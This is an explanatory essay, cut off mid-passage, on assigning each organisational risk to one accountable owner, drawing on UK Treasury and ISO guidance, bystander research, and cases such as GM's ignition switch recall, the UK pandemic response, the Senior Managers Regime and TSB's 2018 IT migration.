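# The named risk owner: assigning each risk to one accountable person

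## What is a risk owner, and what do the standards ask for?

A risk owner is the person who is accountable for how an organisation manages a particular risk and has the authority to manage it. Government departments, companies and project teams appoint risk owners as part of risk management, the work of finding out what could affect their objectives, judging how much it matters and deciding what to do about it. The usual rule is that every identified risk has an owner. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, put that rule into guidance for government bodies in 2004. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines the role in its standards on risk. The wordings differ, and they determine whether a committee or department can own a risk or only a named person can.

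### The basic terms

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be welcome or unwelcome. People usually state a risk as a cause, an event and its consequences, and how they state it matters for ownership. HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2004) gives the example of someone travelling by train from A to B for a meeting. "Failure to get from A to B on time" is no use as a risk, because it only restates the objective in the negative. "Missing the train causes me to be late" is better, because someone can act on it by allowing plenty of time to reach the station.

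A risk register is a table that lists an organisation's risks with their ratings, controls, planned actions and owners. Controls are measures that change a risk or hold it steady. Inherent risk is the exposure before anyone has acted, and residual risk is what remains after the organisation applies its controls. Residual risk should fall within the risk appetite, the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take to reach its objectives.

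Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, including work that other people do. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and several people can share it under one accountable person. Official texts do not always distinguish the two. In 2004 HM Treasury gave the risk owner "responsibility" in one sentence and "accountability" in the next. ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk and also gives everyone in the organisation responsibility for it. Readers therefore need to check which duties a text gives the owner, as well as which word it uses.

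HM Treasury's *The Orange Book*, as updated in June 2025, divides risk management roles using the three lines model, formerly called the "three lines of defence". Managers form the first line, and they own the risks and run the controls day to day. Specialists in the second line, such as compliance teams, monitor and support the managers and help with reporting. Internal audit is the third line and evaluates the work of both. All three lines serve the board and senior management, who are outside them. A specialist who keeps the register therefore does not own the risks in it. An auditor does not own them either. HM Treasury warned in 2004 that internal audit is no substitute for management ownership of risk, and that an audit committee should not own or manage risks itself.

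### The rule in paragraph 3.4

HM Treasury issued a basic introduction to risk management in 2001, and readers soon called it the Orange Book. Its successor, published in October 2004, gives the rule on ownership in paragraph 3.4: "All risks, once identified, should be assigned to an owner". The owner has to ensure that the organisation manages the risk and monitors it over time, and should have enough authority to match that accountability. The owner "may not be the person who actually takes the action". Later UK guidance calls the person who does so the action owner.

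The condition about authority is easy to skip, but without it an organisation could name a junior official as the owner of a risk that only a director can reduce. The official would then be accountable for an outcome they had no means of changing. Allowing a separate action owner lets a senior manager hold a risk whose remedy needs an engineer or a lawyer.

Paragraph 3.4 also covers how finely to divide risks. HM Treasury warns against mistaking groupings, such as "resources" and "environmental", for risks. An organisation should divide risks until it can identify a specific impact and a specific action for each. UK government guidance on project delivery defines the right level of detail as one at which a single owner can monitor and manage the risk. HM Treasury adds that ownership tends to be better when the owners identify the risks themselves, for instance in a workshop, but offers no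 evidence for this.

### Reading a row of the sample register

Annex A of the 2004 book contains a sample register for the journey from A to B. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

| Risk | Inherent impact / likelihood | Controls in place | Residual impact / likelihood | Action planned | Target date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a train | High / High | Catch one train earlier than necessary | High / Low | No further action | – | M.Y. Self |
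| Severe weather stops the train | High / Low | Cannot control | High / Low | Install telephone conferencing as a contingency | August | A.N. Other |
| Engineering works delay the train | High / Medium | Check for works; arrange flexibility with the people at the meeting | Medium / Low | No further action | – | M.Y. Self |

Only the severe-weather row has an entry in every column. Before anyone acts, the impact is high, because the traveller would miss an important meeting, and the likelihood is low. No control is available, so the residual ratings are the same as the inherent ones. The planned action is to provide a telephone conferencing facility by August. This would reduce the impact, because the traveller could take part in the meeting from A, but it would not affect the snow or the train. Once the facility works, somebody needs to rate the impact again, and the owner, A.N. Other, would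 be responsible for making sure this happens.

A person can own a risk without controlling its cause. A.N. Other, for example, can't control the weather but is accountable for the contingency plan.

The names are a small joke ("myself" and "another"), but they have the form of personal names, and they divide the risks between two people even though all three risks threaten the same meeting. The register's weakness is its single "Owner" column, which comes directly after the action and its date. M.Y. Self must own the risks themselves, because those rows have no further action to own. In the weather row, however, A.N. Other could be either the owner of the risk or the person who will install the telephone, and the register has no place to record both.

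### What the owner does over time

The owner's work lasts as long as the risk does, though a register shows only one moment of it. The project delivery guidance describes this work in the most detail. When someone raises a risk, the risk manager checks that it is a risk and assigns an owner. The owner then tests the information supplied with it and investigates how likely the event is, how large the effect would be and how quickly it would arrive.

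The next step is to decide how to respond to the risk. HM Treasury's options in 2004 were to tolerate the risk, treat it with controls, transfer it (through insurance, for example) or terminate the activity that causes it. Whichever option was chosen, organisations were also to look for any opportunity in the uncertainty. Organisations treat most of their risks. They cannot always transfer a risk completely, and a department that contracts out a service generally keeps the risk to its reputation. Under the project guidance, the risk owner assigns the resulting work to one or more named individuals, called action owners, and monitors whether it has the desired effect.

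ISO 31000 describes risk treatment as a loop. The organisation chooses a treatment, carries it out, assesses whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk further. The owner remains responsible for a risk after it is accepted. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an identical adoption of ISO's vocabulary standard ISO 31073, acceptance is an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review.

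An owner can accept residual risk only up to a limit. Under what HM Treasury calls delegated risk appetite, the board agrees the overall amount of risk, and each level of management below it receives its own limit. A risk that counts as high for a small team may count as modest for the department. Under paragraph 5.4 of the 2004 book, organisations can set trigger points for escalation, so that a risk approaching or exceeding the agreed limit goes up to the next level of management. An owner who waits until the risk exceeds the limit may therefore escalate it too late.

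The manager above can then either manage the risk directly, which in effect moves ownership up, or adjust the limit and leave the risk where it was. HM Treasury notes that a higher manager may accept a risk that a lower one could not, because a wider portfolio allows a high risk in one area to be set against low risks elsewhere. Escalation can therefore end with the risk accepted but not reduced.

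Suppose A.N. Other learns in July that the telephone facility will not be ready by August, so the residual impact is still high. If A.N. Other may not accept a high impact alone, they must escalate the risk to the manager rather than leave the row unchanged and rely on mild autumn weather. The manager can then either pay for faster installation or decide that the organisation can tolerate one missed meeting.

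As the facts about a risk change, a different person may be better placed to manage it. The project guidance then calls for a suitable handover with supporting information. It also advises against giving one owner many risks. If the event happens, the risk becomes an "issue" and the team manages it under a separate procedure. A closed risk stays on the register with a note of who closed it, when and why. When a project ends, risks that are still open may need an owner in the organisation that carries on.

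### Person, entity or named individual

ISO's 2009 vocabulary, Guide 73, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the first edition of ISO 31000, uses the same definition, and the *Risk Owner* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, repeats it word for word. Because the definition includes entities, a department, a committee or a subsidiary company can own a risk.

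ISO cut the list of defined terms to eight in the 2018 edition of its guidelines, and "risk owner" is not among them. Under clause 5.4.3, top management and oversight bodies should still "identify individuals who have the accountability and authority to manage risk", with "risk owners" in brackets afterwards. This wording no longer includes entities. ISO's 2022 vocabulary again uses "person or entity", so it does not match the current guidelines.

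The only other change in the 2022 definition is from "a risk" to "risk". This looks more like an editorial change than a new position on ownership, because ISO made the same change in its definitions of risk perception and risk criteria. Read strictly, though, only the older wording ties an owner to one particular risk.

The project delivery guidance is stricter than any of these. There the risk owner is a "named individual", the register has a field for the name, and whoever oversees the whole set of risks must make sure each one has a named owner.

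| Text | Who owns | Name required? | How many owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, Orange Book, 2004 | "An owner" | No, though the sample register has names | An owner for every identified risk |
| Guide 73 and ISO 31000, definition of 2009 | Person or entity | No | No number |
| ISO 31000, clause 5.4.3, 2018 | Individuals | No | No number |
| ISO 31073, 2022, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards | Person or entity | No | No number |
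| UK government, project delivery guidance | Named individual | Yes | A single owner for each risk |

Clause 5.4.3 comes close to requiring a name, because an organisation can hardly identify an individual without knowing who that person is, but it does not require anyone to write the name beside a particular risk. All of these texts are recommendations, worded with "should", and ISO noted in 2009 that it did not intend ISO 31000 for certification.

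The ISO wording may change again. ISO's *Risk management* page lists a committee draft of the third edition of ISO 31000, which will replace the 2018 text. The draft's entry at Serbia's standards institute (ISS), also titled *Risk management*, gives 1 March 2026 as the end of the comment period.

### The current Orange Book

The rule in paragraph 3.4 does not come from the current Orange Book. The phrase "risk owner" does not occur in the text updated on 3 June 2025. HM Treasury revised the book in 2020 and again in 2023. According to HM Treasury's *The Orange Book* (2023), the main purpose of the 2023 revision was to accommodate a second part on risk control.

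That text is looser about ownership. The first line "own" the risks, and the inverted commas are HM Treasury's. Boards should "ensure that there are clear accountabilities for managing risks". When an organisation selects a treatment, it should specify who is accountable and responsible for approving and implementing it. In a tip on planning assurance work, HM Treasury assumes that risk registers already record owners, but it no longer prescribes an owner for each risk, as it did in 2004. The first line is a whole layer of management, which leaves room for diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act.

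One passage does call for an individual, advising the accounting officer (the senior executive official of a public body) to designate someone to lead the overall approach to risk management. That person looks after the framework and need not own any risk. The passage is advisory, because only the book's main principles are mandatory, on a "comply or explain" basis, and none of them mentions owners.

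HM Treasury's Orange Book page, last updated on 18 November 2026, lists no later edition, so the position has not changed. Four supplementary guides were removed from the page on 29 July 2026, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages. Two of them dealt with risk ownership. HM Treasury's *Portfolio Risk Management Guidance* (2023) listed "Risk Owner" as an example role. Organisations were to hold these owners to account for managing their risks, and the owners needed "express authority to support their responsibilities". The Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021) had a report template with a section for the risk owner's own assessment, including the owner's confidence in the plans and key controls.

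HM Treasury said the guides were out of date, contained links to superseded guidance and no longer fully reflected current thinking and practice. The notice contains no objection to risk owners, so the deletion is weak evidence that policy on them changed. The project delivery guidance still requires a named person, and it refers readers to the Orange Book for the principles of good risk management.

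## Why one person, and when is one person not enough?

Suppose five managers on a committee hear about a risk and nobody names an owner. Each manager sees that the risk needs attention and knows that the other four see it too. If one manager does nothing, a colleague may deal with it, and if nobody does, all five share the blame. Speaking up takes time and may be embarrassing if the risk turns out to be trivial. So even a manager who is neither lazy nor callous has a reason to wait.

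When a risk has one named owner, that person can no longer assume that somebody else is dealing with it. An engineer who notices something odd can tell the owner directly, without first getting it onto a meeting's agenda. Inaction also becomes easier to see, because an owner who has done nothing by the target date can't look busy the way a committee can by discussing the risk every month. Naming two joint owners loses much of this benefit, since each can assume that the other is dealing with the risk. The owner doesn't have to be wiser than the group, which can still give advice.

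The argument does depend on diffusion of responsibility being real, and the best-known evidence for it comes from an experiment on strangers.

### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, wanted to explain why, according to the newspapers, 38 witnesses had watched a murder in New York without helping. They sat each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, for what the student thought was a discussion about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, on the next turn, began to choke and beg for help. Only the current speaker's microphone was live, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. They varied how many other listeners the student believed there were, and timed how long she took to leave the room and report the seizure.

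| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided rather than indifferent. Students in the larger groups said the other listeners hadn't affected them, although they were slower to report the seizure. Committee members may be equally poor at judging whether the committee is slowing them down.

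The victim's chance of getting help was better than the percentages suggest. If each of *n* witnesses helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. By the end of the seizure, this gives 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. But the group of five was slower. At 45 seconds, a lone witness had about an even chance of having reported the seizure, while the calculated chance for the group of five was zero.

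Footage of real conflicts also suggests that someone in a crowd usually helps. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera clips of public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of the clips. The clips had about 16 bystanders on average, and each additional one multiplied the odds that somebody would help by about 1.1. The researchers did not test whether each individual holds back more in a crowd, but they accept that finding as well replicated. They also note that later work questions the newspaper story of the 38 witnesses.

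The two studies are compatible, and together they support a narrower case for a single owner. When a group shares a risk, someone will often act eventually, but they may not act soon, and for some risks a late response is of little use.

The result may not carry over directly to organisations. The effect could be weaker at work because colleagues know each other, have assigned jobs and can talk. Darley and Latané thought that communication might have counteracted the diffusion they measured. But the effect could also be stronger, because many organisational risks develop slowly and might hurt people who are somewhere else, so they don't look dangerous. Philpot and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which bystanders held back less when a situation looked dangerous.

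Naming an owner could let everyone else relax. In one variation of the seizure experiment, five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure, in 60 seconds on average. But five is a small number, and nobody had put the premedical student in charge. Neither study involved a company or a named risk owner, so they make the mechanism plausible at work but don't show how large its effect is there.

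### General Motors and the ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled millions of cars because their ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring could pull the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. *General Motors* (Wanasika and Conner, 2018) links more than 100 deaths to the defect. GM forfeited $900 million in a criminal settlement.

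GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. He told the US Senate that his firm had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). Engineers knew from the start of production that the cars could stall but did not consider it a safety issue. The people who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail as well.

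GM opened a problem report on the switch in October 2004. According to a company chronology released by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), it closed the report without action because the part "met requirements". But the switch was far below GM's own specification. In February 2005 GM told its dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. The engineers then brought proposals to two committees, CPIT and VAPIR. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a presentation to VAPIR on 1 March 2005 that offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. VAPIR included engineers from across the car's systems so that somebody would recognise when a fault in one affected another, but they missed that the switch fault affected the airbags.

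MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts from the Valukas report that GM committees kept considering fixes until 2006, without urgency. They had classed the stalling as an inconvenience, so they argued about whether a repair was worth its cost. "No single person owned any decision", Valukas wrote in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014). He often could not establish who had sat on a committee, because minutes were rare. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone agreed to a plan, left the room and did nothing, according to the report as quoted in The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

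Later warnings did not lead to a prompt recall either. GM staff noticed in 2007 that airbags were failing to deploy in Cobalt crashes, and by 2011 they knew there was a pattern and that the switch might be to blame. GM's outside lawyers warned the company that year that it might have to pay punitive damages. The change GM had made to the switch's design did not come to light until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

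Much of this closely fits the argument for a single owner. Warnings reached meetings but went no further, and without minutes nobody could tell who had failed to act. Unlike the students, the committee members could talk freely, but that did not help them.

But the switch did have a person in charge of it, the engineer Ray DeGiorgio, who had taken over responsibility for vehicle switches between 1999 and 2001. Fortune (2014) reports Valukas's finding that DeGiorgio approved a switch well below the lower limit he had specified. In 2006 he authorised a stronger one but left the part number unchanged, which misled investigators for years. He later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch, and under oath he said he did not remember doing so.

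GM therefore had an owner for the switch but none for the whole hazard, which also involved the stalled engine and the airbags. Naming an owner for the hazard in 2004 might not have been enough, because an owner who had been told that the risk was an inconvenient stall could reasonably have tolerated it. Valukas lists individual errors, poor management, lack of training and inadequate policies alongside the "byzantine committee structures", so his findings cannot show how much difference one owner would have made.

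Some critics think Valukas should have looked higher in the company. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" that accepted GM's story of incompetent engineers, lawyers and middle managers. It complained that Valukas had interviewed no one about the 2001 decision to use this switch when a safer design existed. That criticism is more about who was to blame than whether the committees failed, and his report describes the committees in detail.

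### What an owner needs

Part of GM's remedy was to appoint one named person, Jeff Boyer, as its first vice president of global vehicle safety, chief executive Mary Barra told Congress in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). She said he would have "whatever resources he needs", including a senior attorney to speed up information sharing, and that GM had added 35 safety investigators and moved safety decisions to the highest levels of the company. She was speaking two weeks after the report came out, so she could describe these changes but not yet their results.

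The list is a fair guide to what any owner needs besides a title. HM Treasury's 2004 rule was that an owner should have sufficient authority, but authority is of little use without knowledge, time and money. In the sample register, A.N. Other can do little about the telephone conferencing without a budget for it, and may miss the August date without knowing how long installation takes. Someone who owns forty risks on top of a full-time job will rarely look at each one. The register doesn't show any of these problems, because the row has a name in it either way.

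### Many hands

Even a well-equipped owner has trouble when the harm is the sum of many small contributions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He observed that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued for judging individual officials by what they contributed and what they knew, rather than holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything or holding the whole group responsible.

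Thompson was mostly asking who should answer for something that has already happened. A risk owner has to look after something that may happen, and can do so without having caused any of it. Ownership therefore partly solves the problem of many hands, provided that someone can see the combined risk. Suppose ten teams each cut one day of testing from a product, and each cut is small and within the approving manager's limits. Together they remove two working weeks of testing, but each team's register lists only a minor risk with a conscientious owner. Someone has to record "too little testing overall" as a risk before anyone can own it.

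### Lead departments and the pandemic

In its arrangements for national emergencies, the UK assigns each risk to a single government department. Under this lead government department model, the department responsible for a subject day to day also leads on identifying its serious risks and on planning, response and recovery. For a pandemic in England, that was the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). But a pandemic also closes schools, disrupts transport and requires the Treasury to support people's incomes, and DHSC is not responsible for any of these areas.

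According to NHS Providers' (2024) summary, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) found the model "fundamentally unsuited" to whole-system emergencies because a single department has limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC" early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The Inquiry recommended abolishing the model for such emergencies and requiring the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to lead. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments' preparedness, help them correct problems and escalate issues to a Cabinet-level committee.

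The UK Government (2025) agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more but kept the lead department model. It argued that responsibility for a risk should go to the body that understands it best and has the best relationships and mechanisms for dealing with it, and that no single organisation could manage these risks alone. The Cabinet Office now drives preparedness for catastrophic risks, and the government expects it to lead the response to them, "working closely with" the lead department. The Cabinet Office has also published a revised list of lead departments to clarify who owns each risk, and has drawn up plans for individual catastrophic risks with trigger points and decision-making authorities.

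The Inquiry and the government agreed that a pandemic needs a leader, but disagreed about whether it should be the body that knows most about the risk or the one that can direct the others. The Inquiry's case is stronger on authority, since expertise in health does not enable DHSC to direct the Treasury. The government's worry about knowledge is also reasonable, because the Cabinet Office doesn't run hospitals. The government's compromise gives catastrophic risks both kinds of leader, but loses some of the clarity that a single owner is meant to provide. If preparations for the next pandemic fall behind, the lead department and the Cabinet Office could each blame the other.

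The UK Government has since filled in some of the detail. Its response to the Inquiry's Module 2 report lists operational plans that define roles and decision-making in whole-system emergencies, and 2025 guidance that is still addressed to lead departments. The government also published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025.

### One owner, several action owners and someone above

The usual fix for risks like these is to keep the risk owner and the action owners and add a more senior person who owns the larger risk that includes this one. At GM, a vice president might have owned the risk that a car loses power on the road and its occupants lose their protection. A manager under the vice president would have owned the ignition fault and assigned actions to a switch engineer, an airbag engineer and a lawyer who followed the crash claims. The people with the relevant knowledge do the work, and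 someone with authority over all of them can settle disputes about money or priorities.

This works only if somebody has noticed that the parts are connected. Before anyone at GM connected the stalls with the airbags, the company would have recorded two risks, and two diligent owners could have managed them separately for years. A senior owner also depends on reports from below. DeGiorgio's denial misled the safety engineers and would have misled a vice president just as easily, so the second and third lines, which are outside the reporting chain, have to check the facts.

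Some risks are also shared by organisations with nobody above them all. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland answer to their own legislatures for devolved matters, but a virus can cross their borders. Senior officials from all three attend the UK Government's monthly Resilience Steering Board, where they can coordinate their plans. If they disagree on a devolved matter, though, no common superior can overrule them. Separate companies that share a risk are in much the same position unless a contract, a regulator or a law gives someone the authority to decide.

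## Does naming an owner reduce risk, or only fill a column?

A name in the "Owner" column shows that somebody assigned the risk, but not that the owner has thought about it since. An organisation could fill in every row, satisfy its auditors and be no safer than before, and some critics of risk management think this is common.

### Michael Power's critique

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a 2004 lecture to accountants, Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, distinguished the primary risk in a job from the secondary risk to the person doing it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation when the error comes out. Power argued that auditors, other professions, companies and governments were all putting more and more effort into protecting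 themselves.

Power saw internal control as "a responsibility allocation system" that also requires a documentary trail. Under such a system, a risk owner has to worry about both the risk and being unable to prove that they managed it. Producing the proof is often easier than managing the risk. Suppose A.N. Other spends the summer filing monthly updates on the telephone conferencing and copies of emails to the supplier. If the facility is late and snow stops the train, the traveller will still miss the meeting, even though the file shows that the owner was conscientious.

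Power called it "completely rational" for each of these people to avoid blame, and saw no reason for any one of them to stop first. He did not think they were lazy or dishonest. University references, one of his examples, had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to make their own searches. A risk owner has a similar reason to write a vague entry in the register, because somebody might quote a precise one at an inquiry.

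After the financial crisis, Power turned to enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks in one system. *The risk management of nothing* (2009) argued that it followed the "logic of the audit trail" and that the security it offered was at worst illusory. According to the paper, which Eight to Late's blog review *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) quotes at length, compliance is hard work but "cognitively comfortable" because it lets people feel they are doing things properly. Imagining what else could go wrong is uncomfortable, and compliance leaves little time for it. Power also thought that embedding risk management in each unit did little about risks that arise from the connections between units. GM's engineers had this problem when they considered the stalling without considering the airbags.

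This argument is based on observation. Power began the 2004 lecture with an "impressionistic" review, as he called it, of twenty years of accountancy magazines, and he did not measure how often owners neglect their risks. *Artefacts of risk management*, a later essay of his, describes practitioners as sometimes resisting the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes giving in to it. Naming an owner may therefore be more than a formality in some organisations.

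### Scapegoats and bad news

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood described how government officeholders try to limit blame through what they say, the procedures they follow and how they divide formal responsibility. Naming a risk owner is one way to divide responsibility. A director who expects a project to fail can therefore name a subordinate as the owner of its main risk, and later use the register to make that person the scapegoat.

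A risk owner who expects trouble for reporting a high risk may report a medium one and hope that things improve before the next review. The owner's managers then see a reassuring register and have no reason to help. When a committee owns the risk, several people know the facts, and any of them might mention the problem.

Caution doesn't protect public officials from blame either. Inquiries often find that officials took risks with public money without enough thought from senior managers, according to *Business Risk Management in Government*, yet critics accuse officials almost as often of being too risk-averse. An official who may be criticized whether or not they act will find it safest to follow the procedure and keep a record.

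### Real and nominal owners

Defenders of the rule can reply that people would still want to avoid blame if no owner were named. A committee can also hide who failed to act, as GM's did. Documents have honest uses too, since an owner's successor needs to know what the owner tried and an auditor needs something to check.

Power himself accepted that the claimed benefits of risk management had considerable support. He wanted organisations to question their own controls and let staff admit failures without blame, and he wanted the public to accept that reasonable judgements can turn out wrong. Some practitioners agreed with him. *Is risk management dangerous?*, a sponsor's article on the trade site Risk.net, recommended his essay to everyone who shapes risk management in an institution. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how organisations apply the rule.

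Three questions help to tell a real owner from a nominal one. Can the owner stop or delay the activity that causes the risk? An owner who can't must persuade someone who can, and that person is arguably the real owner. Can the owner spend money on controls without a long approval process? Could the owner have refused the role? Someone who can refuse can insist on a budget and enough time before accepting. If every suitable manager refuses, the organisation has also learned something about the risk.

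Owners may not use the powers they have on paper, so it helps to check what they have done. A real owner will probably have raised a rating, escalated a risk or moved a deadline at some point. If no rating in a large register has worsened for a year, the organisation may have been lucky, or its owners may be afraid to report bad news. These are rules of thumb, and an owner who passes all of them could still manage the risk badly.

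### Evidence on the three lines model

There is little research on the wider system of roles. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reviews it before proposing the three lines model for AI companies. The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation did, and the figure was 96% among financial institutions.

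Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence concerned internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the study was small and measured perceptions. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked closer adherence to first- and second-line practices with better financial performance. However, profitable companies aren't necessarily safe, and they may follow these practices more closely because they have more money to spend on risk management.

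Randomised trials of how companies organise themselves are hard to run, as Schuett points out, and companies implement the model so differently that they are difficult to compare. He treats scandals at organisations that used the model as weak evidence against it, because those organisations may have implemented it badly. Its popularity is weak evidence for it, because organisations may keep it out of habit. These studies deal with internal audit or with whole lines of the model, so they cannot show what a named owner adds.

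### The Senior Managers Regime

UK banking is the nearest thing to a large trial of personal accountability. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016, and regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

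Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave. Each senior manager must have a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the duties they are accountable for, and the firm produces a map of how these duties fit together. Some responsibilities, such as the firm's approach to outsourcing, must go to a named senior manager so that they aren't left unassigned.

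A statement of responsibilities covers a whole job, whereas a risk register assigns risks one at a time. The difference is smaller in practice, because the PRA, in its letters to firms, increasingly asks for a senior manager to take responsibility for a particular key risk.

Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. They don't break the rules merely because something goes wrong there. When judging whether a manager's steps were reasonable, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly. The test resembles Power's call to tolerate reasonable judgements that turn out badly, but it also gives managers a good reason to keep records of every step.

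### The regulator's evaluation

In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers of different sizes, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime and another to the staff who ran it. The PRA also interviewed practitioners and advisers, examined regulatory data and used an internal survey of its own supervisors from 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports these results:

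| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Behaviour in the industry had changed for the better | 94% |
| Firms | Behaviour in the industry had changed for the better | 96% |
| Senior managers | Their own and close colleagues' working practices had improved | 83% |
| Firms | It was easier, at least occasionally, to hold individuals to account | 94% |
| Firms | Risk aversion had increased | About half |
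| PRA supervisors | The regime had helped them hold individuals to account | About 70% |

These figures are weak evidence that the regime reduced risk. The firms were answering a regulator that approves their senior managers and can fine them, and the PRA advised "a degree of caution" for this reason. The survey also did not measure behaviour before and after 2016 or compare these firms with similar ones outside the regime. Banks had faced many other reforms since the crisis, so respondents could not easily tell which reform had caused any improvement. Even if behaviour did improve, failures may not have become less frequent.

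In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the financial institutions concerned. This is a lesser concern, because a balanced sample of 120 can represent a much larger group if people answer candidly.

The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is more persuasive than managers' judgments of their own regime, because employees were describing their bosses. However, the group surveyed grew over those years, and there was again no comparison group.

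The administrative data are harder to interpret. In about four and a half years, the PRA supervised roughly 7,850 senior management posts but received only 16 notifications that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may not have been reporting. Firms did cut bonuses after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to the effect of earlier pay rules. The FCA also took little enforcement action, opening 34 investigations under the regime up to September 2020 and imposing one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*.

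There were also signs of the defensive record-keeping that Power described. Some firms told the PRA that they had become more risk-averse partly because they didn't know how much documentation it expected. In an industry survey, UK Finance's *SMCR* found that senior managers clearly understood how the regulators could hold them to account, but some respondents complained that a focus on recording decisions drew attention away from culture.

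### The owner of TSB's migration risk

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its IT from a platform run by Lloyds, its former parent, to a new one. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected about 1.9 million customers and was not resolved until December.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, describes a bank with plenty of formal ownership. TSB's risk register named Abarca as the owner of the risk that the migration would make services unstable and harm customers. He was an active owner who led the IT function, chaired the committee that oversaw the migration and was "instrumental" in postponing it in 2017, when TSB was not ready. TSB also had all three lines of defence in place, and outside consultants wrote more than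 40 reports on the programme.

SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish owner Sabadell, built and ran the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. A few services moved to the new platform early and ran into trouble. In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still did not understand its exposure to SABIS and those suppliers. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

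Before the move, each executive signed a statement that their part of the bank was ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that TSB could rely on this. The confirmation was a letter of 5 April, written before SABIS had finished testing. It cited assurances that SABIS had requested only the day before, from three of the four suppliers it considered critical. The fourth supplier's assurance arrived on 10 April. All but one of the assurances listed unfinished tasks or tests, but Abarca did not ask for an update before the decision to go ahead on 18 April. The board received a 972-page memorandum, but the letter was not in its papers.

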